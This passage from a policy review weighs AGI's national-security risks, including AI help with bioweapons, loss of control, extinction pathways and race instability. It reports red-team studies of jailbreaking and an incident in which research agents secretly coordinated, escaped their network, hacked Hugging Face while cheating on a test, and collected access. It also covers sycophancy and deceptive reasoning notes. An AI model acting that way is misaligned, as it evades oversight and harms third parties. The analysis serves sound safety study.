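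Partial automation would still make a lead more valuable. If research ran five times faster, a six-month lead would be worth 30 months of research at the old pace. But in spring 2026 no company showed signs of pulling far ahead of the rest. Even the jump made by Claude Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability put Anthropic only about four months ahead of OpenAI.

People can easily misjudge how much AI speeds up technical work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a 2025 trial by the research group METR in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is a poor guide to its present effect, but the programmers' error is still a reason to be wary of developers' impressions of their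 own progress.

The review also sets out the case for slow diffusion. Regulators have to approve new uses, companies have to settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganize their work, and somebody has to build the infrastructure. Supporters of fast diffusion reply that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. That figure reflects curiosity more than the depth of change in how businesses worked, which is the subject of Ding's argument.

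These obstacles would do little to slow automated research, because an AI company can use its own models without waiting for regulators or customers. The main constraint on this research would be computing power, since automated researchers run on chips. Kahl estimates that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. If AI research became fully automated, the US would therefore be more likely to extend its lead than to lose it.

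Even so, a lead in research would become a lead in national power only when armies and industries used the results, and obstacles to that use remain. Horowitz says it is not yet clear how closely a country's security benefits track how advanced its AI is. The case for the marathon is strong as long as rivals can catch up before the leader turns its better AI into factories, weapons and wealth. It fails if AI does nearly all AI research and also greatly speeds up deployment. Governments that plan for a marathon should therefore track how much AI research still depends on people, because this would warn them earlier than an announcement that someone has built AGI.

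## Weapons of mass destruction built by nonexperts

Mitre and Predd's third problem is the "malicious mentor", an AI that coaches nonexperts through building weapons of mass destruction. It would be more useful than a manual because it could explain a step again in simpler words to someone without the background knowledge, and suggest what to change after a failure. Matheny warned Congress in 2023 that AI could help people develop biological weapons, and most of RAND's research on this problem is about biology.

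Even a well-advised attacker has to get materials, do the practical work without being caught, and deliver the result. Some of that work takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Mitre suggested that AI agents might narrow this gap between knowing and doing by performing some of the tasks themselves. If an agent does the computer work, a person has only the physical work left, and malware, which was Mitre's example, requires hardly any.

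Biological attacks have been rare and mostly ineffective. The Global Terrorism Database records 36 of them among 209,706 attacks over 50 years, with a median of zero deaths. RAND cited these figures in its first experiment on AI and biological weapons, which tested whether AI was likely to change this record.

### The 2024 red-team study

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked groups of three researchers to play malicious actors and write a plan for a biological attack. Three of the 12 main groups worked on each of four scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one group had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two AI models, called A and B. Each group had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

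Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores into one "viability" score, using a geometric mean so that a plan had to do well on both to rate highly.

Three extra groups tested different kinds of attackers in one scenario. Two had operational experience but little experience with biology or AI. The third was skilled at jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) but lacked biological or operational experience.

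| Groups | Access | Average viability |
|---|---|---|
| Four main groups | Internet only | 3.52 |
| Four main groups | Internet and model A | 3.64 |
| Four main groups | Internet and model B | 2.96 |
| One group with little biology or AI experience | Internet and model A | 2.12 |
| One group with little biology or AI experience | Internet and model B | 1.25 |
| One group of jailbreaking specialists | Internet and model B | 5.24 |

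Among the main groups, those with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average than those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough for an effective attack. Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. Model B refused less often, but its users had to spend time checking its answers.

The jailbreaking specialists had the best score, but their success came mostly from careful reading of academic papers. They also skipped the formal scoring process, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put them behind the best of the main groups.

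Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. They did not measure how far beyond, and they tested only planning, not laboratory work. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) discussed the limitations of this and similar studies, and described RAND as concluding that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a nonstate actor. The data do not support a claim that broad. The study compared only 12 plans, and its reported statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way. AI could therefore have improved the plans by as much as 0.8 points without the study detecting it.

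The study also provides little evidence about a malicious mentor. The main groups were supposed to include someone with relevant biology experience, so they were not the nonexperts Mitre had in mind. The two groups closest to his description did badly even with AI, but no similar group worked without it, so there is no way to tell whether the AI helped them.

### Brent and McKelvey's challenge

Two other RAND authors, Brent and McKelvey (2025), reached a much more alarming conclusion about newer models. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argue that safety assessments overrate the importance of tacit knowledge and rely on poor tests. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who, without formal expertise, carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive for his 2011 attack, and infer that a motivated person can accomplish a lot with written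 instructions.

Brent and McKelvey then held conversations with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that all three gave accurate guidance for producing live poliovirus, which they used as a test case for other viruses. In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, they recommended better tests but thought these might already be too late to help much.

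The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The models were about a year apart, and the researchers asked different questions. Mouton and colleagues measured whether people with AI wrote better plans than people without it. Brent and McKelvey checked whether a model's instructions were right, with no comparison group. A correct answer adds little danger if an attacker could have found it just as easily in a library, but a model that gathers scattered information and explains it clearly may still save a beginner months.

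Neither study had anyone follow the instructions in a laboratory. The Norwegian case shows that one determined amateur could do difficult chemistry, but making explosives is different from working with living organisms, and the case doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Brent and McKelvey argue well that assessors should stop treating tacit knowledge as a reliable barrier, but their evidence doesn't show how much of a barrier remains.

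### What novices managed in a real laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps novices do laboratory work comes from a randomized trial by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus. Participants worked alone with a harmless virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading AI models from mid-2025, with the filters that block dangerous biology requests switched off.

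Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI either reducing the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The AI group showed signs of a modest benefit along the way, getting further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In that group, 69 percent succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

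A November 2026 analysis by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and RAND makes it less certain that this result shows novices fail for lack of hands-on skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 members of the AI group as choosing the right materials, a step that people can do entirely on a computer. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began the laboratory work with a combination and a method that could have succeeded, and 12 of those succeeded.

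The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent calculated from the original count. At that higher rate, about 25 of the 60 people who requested materials would have succeeded, instead of 12, if all of them had received and followed correct advice. This estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right answer despite bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work. It also covers only one of the tasks that an attacker would have to complete.

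Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. The researchers think trials with these models could find a larger benefit. The 2025 trial is therefore better evidence about the models of its time than about a lasting limit on what AI can teach.

### From giving advice to doing the work

AI already helps novices much more with computer-based biology tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of such tasks and found that AI substantially improved their performance. If agents take over the computer-based work entirely, a novice's ability to ask good questions and recognize bad answers will matter less.

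RAND has begun testing whether AI agents can use specialist biology software. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents could take the first steps, which could lower the expertise needed to use the software. In another RAND evaluation, *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), AI models produced working designs for DNA. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, expects that agents may increasingly coordinate several biology tools and automated laboratory equipment from start to finish. Automated equipment would be the most relevant to Mitre's concern, since it could replace some of the manual skill that novices lack.

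Older tests are becoming less useful for tracking this risk. In August 2026, Ellison, Lee and colleagues reported in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology test questions no longer reveal differences between models. Models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

Trained scientists may benefit from AI before nonexperts do. Brent and McKelvey criticized existing tests for overlooking how AI helps already skilled people. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). A trained scientist has the laboratory skills that most of the 153 novices lacked, so a little good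 advice could help them more. Mitre and Predd's label for the problem could lead officials to focus on nonexperts and overlook trained scientists.

### Fearon's ranking of the dangers

Fearon, who doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence, thinks its most worrying effect on security would be to give individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction. In his chapter of the collection from Kreps and colleagues, he says AGI would speed up an existing trend. The dangers he lists include chemical weapons, laboratory accidents and perhaps radiological weapons. He also worries about propaganda that destroys trust within societies.

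Fearon is slightly less worried about states using such weapons, because a state has to fear retaliation, may be bound by treaties, and must avoid infecting its own people. A lone attacker or doomsday cult may not care about any of this. He argues that if AGI let individuals everywhere create and release deadly, highly infectious diseases, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

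Even a small increase in access can matter when many people might misuse it. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people would release a pandemic virus if they could, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding in any year. The world could then expect one attack a century. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, there would be one about every 71 years, and if it made success ten times as likely, one every decade.

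Fearon presents his ranking as a guess about what AGI would change. A nuclear war could still be worse than any terrorist attack, but it is already possible, and Fearon doubts that AGI would make starting one much more attractive. The historical record is the main reason to doubt the other half of his ranking, which concerns terrorism. He acknowledges that nonstate groups have found it hard to produce and deliver a weapon in large quantities, and that governments can detect work on that scale more easily. A disease that spreads by itself would avoid much of that difficulty, but he cites a 2025 review that found experts divided on whether anyone could design an effective one.

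His ranking is persuasive if AI keeps getting better at the steps where novices fail. The laboratory trial does not show that this has happened, but the later analysis gives good reason to expect some improvement.

### Why winning a race would not help much

A country that reaches AGI first would still be vulnerable to weapons built by nonexperts. An attacker could use another country's model or an older one, and an infectious disease could spread to the leading country as easily as to its rivals. Rivals therefore share an interest in keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, even while they compete in other areas.

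The problem is also a reason to control access, and such controls can apply to more than AI models. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026), a paper with RAND contributors, recommends filtering the inputs and outputs of biological AI tools, enforcing existing protections on materials and equipment, and checking records before a company makes DNA to order. It also calls for better ways to detect outbreaks and trace their source. Harvard's Belfer Center wants the United States to keep its lead in AI and biotechnology, but it finds that safeguards on the leading models are mostly voluntary and that rules on screening DNA orders do not cover the whole private market.

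Such controls have drawbacks. Fearon points out that wide access to these tools probably has enormous scientific benefits, and that monitoring forbidden work would be much harder than it is for nuclear weapons. Screening DNA orders is a sensible place to start because it interferes less with ordinary research than restricting who may use an AI model for biology, and it works whichever model the customer used.

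Speed matters because attack is currently easier than defense, as RAND's Casey Aveggio and colleagues concluded in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* in August 2025. Mouton and colleagues write that a university laboratory might recreate a dangerous virus for as little as $100,000, while developing a complex vaccine against it could cost over $1 billion. If defenses take six years to build and dangerous AI is eight years away, a country that starts now finishes two years early. If a race brings that AI forward to four years away, the country is exposed for two years.

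A race to build better AI would probably speed up the danger more than the defenses. A country with a lead could use its best models to help develop medicines before attackers had anything similar, but new technology is not the main thing the defenses lack. CGSR (2026), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarized a workshop which found that the technologies for a strong defense are largely available, but that nobody has yet joined them into a working system. The workshop also found that almost nobody has experience working between government and industry on the problem. Faster AI progress would do little to train such people or to make agencies and companies work together.

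## AI systems beyond human control

The fourth problem Mitre and Predd identify is "artificial entities", AI systems with enough autonomy and agency to count as independent actors in world affairs. A system fits this description if it makes far-reaching decisions that no human told it to make, whether or not it is conscious or hostile.

In his Senate statement, Mitre distinguished autonomy, misalignment and loss of control. Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its computer network. The agent is autonomous if it decides for itself which repairs to make. It is misaligned if it does something its operators did not intend, such as deleting customers' files to free up space. The company has lost control if its staff cannot stop or correct the misaligned agent, perhaps because it has copied itself to computers they cannot reach. Many autonomous systems do what their operators want, and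 an operator who notices a misaligned one can usually switch it off.

Loss of control over an AI system can be reversible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan comes too late, so governments would have to invest beforehand in limiting what an AI could attack.

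Security planners can't treat an AI that has escaped human control as another hostile state. A state has territory, leaders and a population to protect, and other governments can threaten these or negotiate with it. An escaped AI may run in many places at once, including on computers its victims depend on, so a country that attacked it could shut down its own hospitals and banks. Perhaps nobody will know what it is trying to do or whether any threat would affect it. It may belong to a friendly company that is as alarmed as everyone else. It could also spread to every country, which makes rival governments potential partners.

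### Could AI cause human extinction?

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, led a 2025 study of the worst case, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that he worked with an engineer and a mathematician, starting from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count catastrophes that left survivors.

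| Pathway | Main obstacle for the AI | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000-plus warheads could not hit everyone or irradiate all farmland, and the ash would fall short of what the dinosaurs' meteor produced | Cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive |
| Engineered pandemics | Some communities would isolate themselves | A plausible extinction threat |
| Climate change | Ordinary warming would leave habitable places, so the AI would need far more potent gases and would have to evade international monitoring | Possible with those gases, but not with carbon dioxide alone |

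The hardest part would be killing the last survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Even at 99.9999 percent, about 8,000 would remain. To cause extinction through climate change, the AI would have to arrange production of a few hundred megatons of potent greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year.

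Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective and gain control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing for long enough. It would also have to keep running without human support, because causing extinction would take further action after society began to collapse. Vermeer judges extinction very hard to cause but not impossible, and thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident.

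The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI in lasting control of humanity could take its time and order people to do much of the killing. It would also no longer need to hide, which would largely remove one of Vermeer's four requirements. The objection assumes that the AI has already taken control, which may be the hardest step. But it shows that "very hard" applies to an AI facing people who can still resist. Officials who want to prevent extinction should therefore worry most about the earlier point at which people permanently lose control.

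Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development because people greatly value its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. This is a value judgment that the study's findings don't settle. His argument also leaves open whether to develop AI more slowly. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the potent gases, improve pandemic surveillance and fund AI safety research, all of which would be useful even if no AI ever tried to harm anyone.

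### Robot Insurgency and the problem of attribution

Vermeer also helped write the report on RAND's Robot Insurgency games, in which a much less capable AI still overwhelms the government. The games open with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, amid reports of similar attacks around the world. By the time players learn in the second turn that AI agents were responsible, the agents have spread worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

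In all four runs, Smith and colleagues found, the players' advice depended on who they thought had attacked.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favored | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Vital partner |

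The players saw that these responses were incompatible. If the United States mobilized against China and then discovered that an AI was responsible, it would have antagonized the country whose help it most needed. They therefore wanted a way to find out quickly where an AI agent came from, who owned it, and whether the attack was deliberate. They doubted the government could do this alone, because most AI experts work for private companies and other companies own the affected networks.

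Players did not yet know who was responsible, so they looked for steps that made sense whoever it was. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The games also exposed the lack of a response plan. Players wanted to identify compromised machines, track them and shut them down, but they did not know whether the government could do so without shutting down everything. When they tried to decide which infrastructure to unplug first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Some players wanted physical off switches, because an AI could disable switches that rely on software. Others worried that letting the government turn off so many private products could threaten security and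 civil rights.

Once players knew that the enemy was an AI, they wanted:

- backup systems for finance, food and health care
- communications that the AI had not compromised
- a channel to Beijing, set up in advance
- ways to counterattack, from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics
- rules of engagement for fighting something that exists mainly in cyberspace

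They disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

By the second turn, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread too far. This follows from how the team wrote the scenario, but it illustrates why early detection and resilient infrastructure matter. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players some items on the wish list, such as rapid attribution, to see whether the crisis goes better.

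### Preparing for an emergency

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, concentrates on detecting a loss of control early and containing it. It defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition is broader than Mitre's extreme case because it does not require the AI to resist being turned off.

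RAND researchers found weaknesses at each stage of a response to a loss of control. Governments and developers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best. Detection relies mostly on developers testing and monitoring their own models, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Anyone can modify an open model with little oversight. Companies' safety policies set no clear threshold at which an incident becomes an emergency. Ordinary cybersecurity tools are essential but may not contain an advanced AI, especially if it has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

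Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. They want developers to write and practice escalation procedures and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They say governments should consider requiring companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and help keep model weights secure. These proposals cost little compared with rebuilding national infrastructure, and many would help with accidents far smaller than the one in Robot Insurgency. In July 2026, RAND's Jackson went further, arguing that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, so countries will need to be good at absorbing them.

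### The swarm that broke into Hugging Face

That same month, a real incident tested several of these ideas. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal service, and then to reach the internet through it.

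An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. While fixing that problem, staff erased the message board without knowing what it was. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests, and by 8 July agents had set up a new board. Agents stuck on a difficult test then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for answers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

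No human directed the attack. Some agents called themselves a "swarm", which had about a thousand members according to *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit.

The agents' motive for the break-in was trivial. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already found the correct answer by cheating but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had got it. The break-in did not improve their scores.

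The incident is clear evidence of autonomy and misalignment. It was also a temporary loss of control, because OpenAI could not stop an operation it did not know about. An alert exposed the operation on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and nearly ten weeks after the first message. Once staff understood what was happening, they began stopping the tests, and OpenAI later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. The loss of control was far more limited than in Mitre's extreme case or the global spread in Robot Insurgency.

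Some of the agents' behavior is nevertheless relevant to more serious scenarios. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group. They did not need a hostile aim to start acquiring the means to do harm. Mitre's worry about shutdown rests on similar reasoning, because staying on, like having access, is useful for almost any goal.

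Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how the company's public products behave. But the lower safeguards don't explain everything, because the unauthorized messages began during training, before the test. OpenAI also found that one training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made the model more likely to try similar methods later.

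Kokotajlo told the Senate that the models had undergone some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. He also said the agents knew they were exceeding their assignments. OpenAI's records support this for at least some of them. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, then turned back to the goal. The attack bears out Somani and colleagues' warning that good behavior in tests may not carry over to other settings.

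Investigators could read such reasoning because the models wrote it out as they worked. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that these notes do not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make deceptive notes less likely. Kokotajlo expects the notes to become less informative as AI advances, and fears that better hackers will also be better at hiding what they did.

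### Who did it, and who could stop it

The incident also reproduced the attribution problem from RAND's games. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in, but did not know which model was behind the attack, even though it had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI connected the attack to its own system on 20 July and announced this the next day.

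Nobody died, so no president had to choose a response during those days. In a deadly attack, four or five days could be too long, and a less cooperative owner might never come forward. The players' request for faster attribution therefore seems justified. Somani and colleagues suggested considering a legal duty to report incidents, but this would help only when the owner knows what its AI has done.

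In August, OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks and announced new procedures. Monitoring tools should now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, Fortune reported. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. In July, agents went from a single Hugging Face server to broad control of several clusters in about a day, so responding within an hour would have been a great improvement. The rule still depends on someone or something recognizing the behavior as worrying, which OpenAI failed to do in May.

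The company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The two pauses show that a leading developer can halt expensive work without a government order. They also suggest that the first fixes were not enough to keep research models off the internet.

Outside checks remain limited. The research group METR investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, but Kokotajlo said METR had only six days on OpenAI's premises and could not examine other incidents involving rogue swarms. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute also disclosed security incidents that summer. Such disclosures are useful but depend on what developers notice and choose to report, so they are a poor guide to how often AI systems escape their limits.

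### What national security officials expect

A survey published in September 2026 suggests that people in government took loss of control seriously before they heard about the swarm. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from 111 national security specialists, 87 percent of them current or former US government employees. The survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face's announcement.

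The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33 percent. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. Part of this spread may come from the question's ambiguity. "Outside human control" could mean a permanent takeover or just a few days of unauthorized hacking, which had already happened by the time the survey closed.

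Respondents were less worried about mass death. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Many apparently think people could lose control of an AI and survive, which fits Vermeer's finding that extinction would be very hard to cause.

Even so, many thought the danger was greater than society should accept. Of the 56 people who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and a limit on the risk society should accept, 45 percent put their estimate in a higher range than their limit, and another 16 percent put both in the same range.

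These figures do not represent officials in general. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and they acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important issue. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The answers are better evidence that some experienced security officials are concerned about losing control of AI than of how likely that loss of control is.

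The respondents' views on preparedness draw more directly on their experience. Asked whether operators could detect a runaway agent, intervene and restore safe behavior, 48 percent said it depended entirely on how people had set up the system, and 26 percent thought it difficult or impossible. They split evenly, at 39 percent each, on whether reliable warning signs would appear before human-level AI. In written comments, several pointed out that the government has no framework for acting on a warning. Somani and colleagues had identified much the same gap a year earlier.

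Another 39 percent ranked the gradual handover of decisions to AI among their top three threats. Kokotajlo described to the Senate how this could happen inside AI companies, as researchers come to rely on AI-written explanations of their own systems' behavior. RAND's games and emergency plans are poorly suited to this kind of loss of control, because there would be no attack or escape to prompt officials to act. A government could try to slow the handover by requiring people to keep the skills and access they need to check an AI's work, even when the AI is faster.

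## Instability during the race

Mitre and Predd's fifth problem, instability, could arise even if nobody ever builds AGI. Governments act on their beliefs about AGI, which may be wrong, so two countries could go to war over it when neither is close to having it.

Fearon, who doubts that AGI would produce decisive weapons, accepts that this problem deserves some attention from policymakers. He thinks AGI could plausibly be more destabilizing if it came sooner, because leaders would be more likely to panic.

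### From belief to conflict

The path from belief to conflict has four steps:

1. Leaders come to believe that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever builds it first will stay ahead.
2. They look at a rival's progress, which they can see only in part, and fear that they are falling behind.
3. They speed up by accepting less testing and weaker security, or they try to slow the rival through sabotage or a preventive attack.
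4. The rival notices, decides that its own fears were justified, and responds in kind.

The United States went partway down this path in the late 1950s, when many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, a supposed lead known as the "missile gap". The US hurried to build more missiles of its own. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful.

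The AI race shows signs of the first two steps. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World*, current and former White House insiders think losing the technological lead to China is a bigger danger than AI escaping human control. TIME reports that this belief, more than any other, defines the US government's approach to AI.

The third step occurs in a board game about the future of AI, in which teams play governments and technology companies. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers report that the companies usually end up racing. The companies stress safety when talking to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that think they are behind sometimes use military force to stop the front-runner from deploying its AI. Players probably attack more readily than real leaders would, because no one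 dies in the game.

Fear is not enough to cause a war. Mueller points out that something must first make leaders interested in using force, and then deterrence must fail, meaning they decide an attack is worth the risk. A government could be terrified of a rival's AI and still not bomb its data centers, because the rival has nuclear weapons.

Uncertainty could also either encourage an attack or prevent one. *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Mueller, 2025) argues that it might make the pressure to act especially strong, but that leaders who cannot tell how large or close the danger is might instead avoid great risks. RAND's newsletter *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* puts more weight on the second effect, arguing that intelligence about a rival's AI would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because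 there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

### Kreps's case for a faster, more open race

In essays commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, two outside authors disagree about the main danger. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks it is uncertainty, while Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks it is speed.

Kreps begins with the security dilemma, which she takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. When one state makes itself safer, others may feel less safe. If they can't tell whether its new weapons are for defense or attack, they assume the worst and arm themselves too, and each side may start to think striking early would be safer. Her evidence comes from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects AI to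 be harder to judge than nuclear weapons because progress is hidden in data, code and private computers.

On this view, the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when everyone knows that powerful AI is coming but not how close the others are to building it. Kreps assumes AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so this period could be long. Moving through it faster would leave less time in which mistakes could happen.

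She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments and companies could run their own AI simulations under shared rules to forecast, for example, how sanctions would hurt the country imposing them or how a blockade would affect the target country's politics. Rivals whose forecasts roughly agreed would be less likely to misread each other in a crisis.

Kreps's argument assumes that the race is not secret and that the main governments and companies can follow each other's progress through published test results, disclosures about models and signs of how much computing power each is using. They would not have to reveal how their models work.

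The weakest step in Kreps's argument is the claim that a faster race would make countries more open. A country racing to get ahead has good reasons to hide its work. Kreps admits that an open country could lose out to a secretive one, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. She replies that even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake, so they could become more open in small steps. That may be true, but it does not explain why a faster race would make them more willing to do so.

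Shortening the dangerous period also helps only if the added speed doesn't make each year much more dangerous. As an invented example, suppose the risk of war over AI is 1 percent a year. If AGI is 20 years away, the total risk is about 18 percent. If AGI comes in ten years instead, the total falls to about 10 percent. But if the faster race doubles the yearly risk to 2 percent, the total over those ten years is again about 18 percent.

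Fearon gives a reason to doubt the benefits Kreps expects from AGI. He argues that even AGI could not predict whether the US and China will fight in a particular year, or whether a war would turn nuclear, because the outcome depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. Kreps asks only for rough probabilities that both sides accept, but there have been no wars between nuclear-armed great powers to test them against. A government would have little reason to trust a forecast that implied it should back down, especially if a rival had built the simulator.

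Accurate information can also make a rival more desperate. The satellite photographs of 1961 calmed Washington, but that October the US announced publicly that it was far ahead. Some historians think this embarrassment encouraged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to put missiles in Cuba the following year. A country that learns for certain that it is losing the AI race may likewise become more afraid.

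### Brundage's case that speed is the danger

Brundage's three main premises are that AI will improve very quickly, that it is hard to make safe and secure, and that there are rewards for being first. He concludes that companies and countries will cut corners, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable and governments use it for national security.

His evidence of corner-cutting comes from companies:

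- **Safety policies.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do.
- **Testing.** In 2025, outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks with a new model. Two years earlier, companies sometimes held models back for many months.
- **Security.** RAND researchers found that leading companies were years away from being able to keep out sophisticated state attackers, although the same companies expected to build extremely capable AI within months or years.

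Brundage considers the more innocent explanation that tests are shorter because companies have become better at testing. He replies that if this were the only reason, they would be catching more problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people using Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding tools reported that the AI cheated on programming problems. This is a fair reply, although a few well-known failures do not show how many problems the companies caught.

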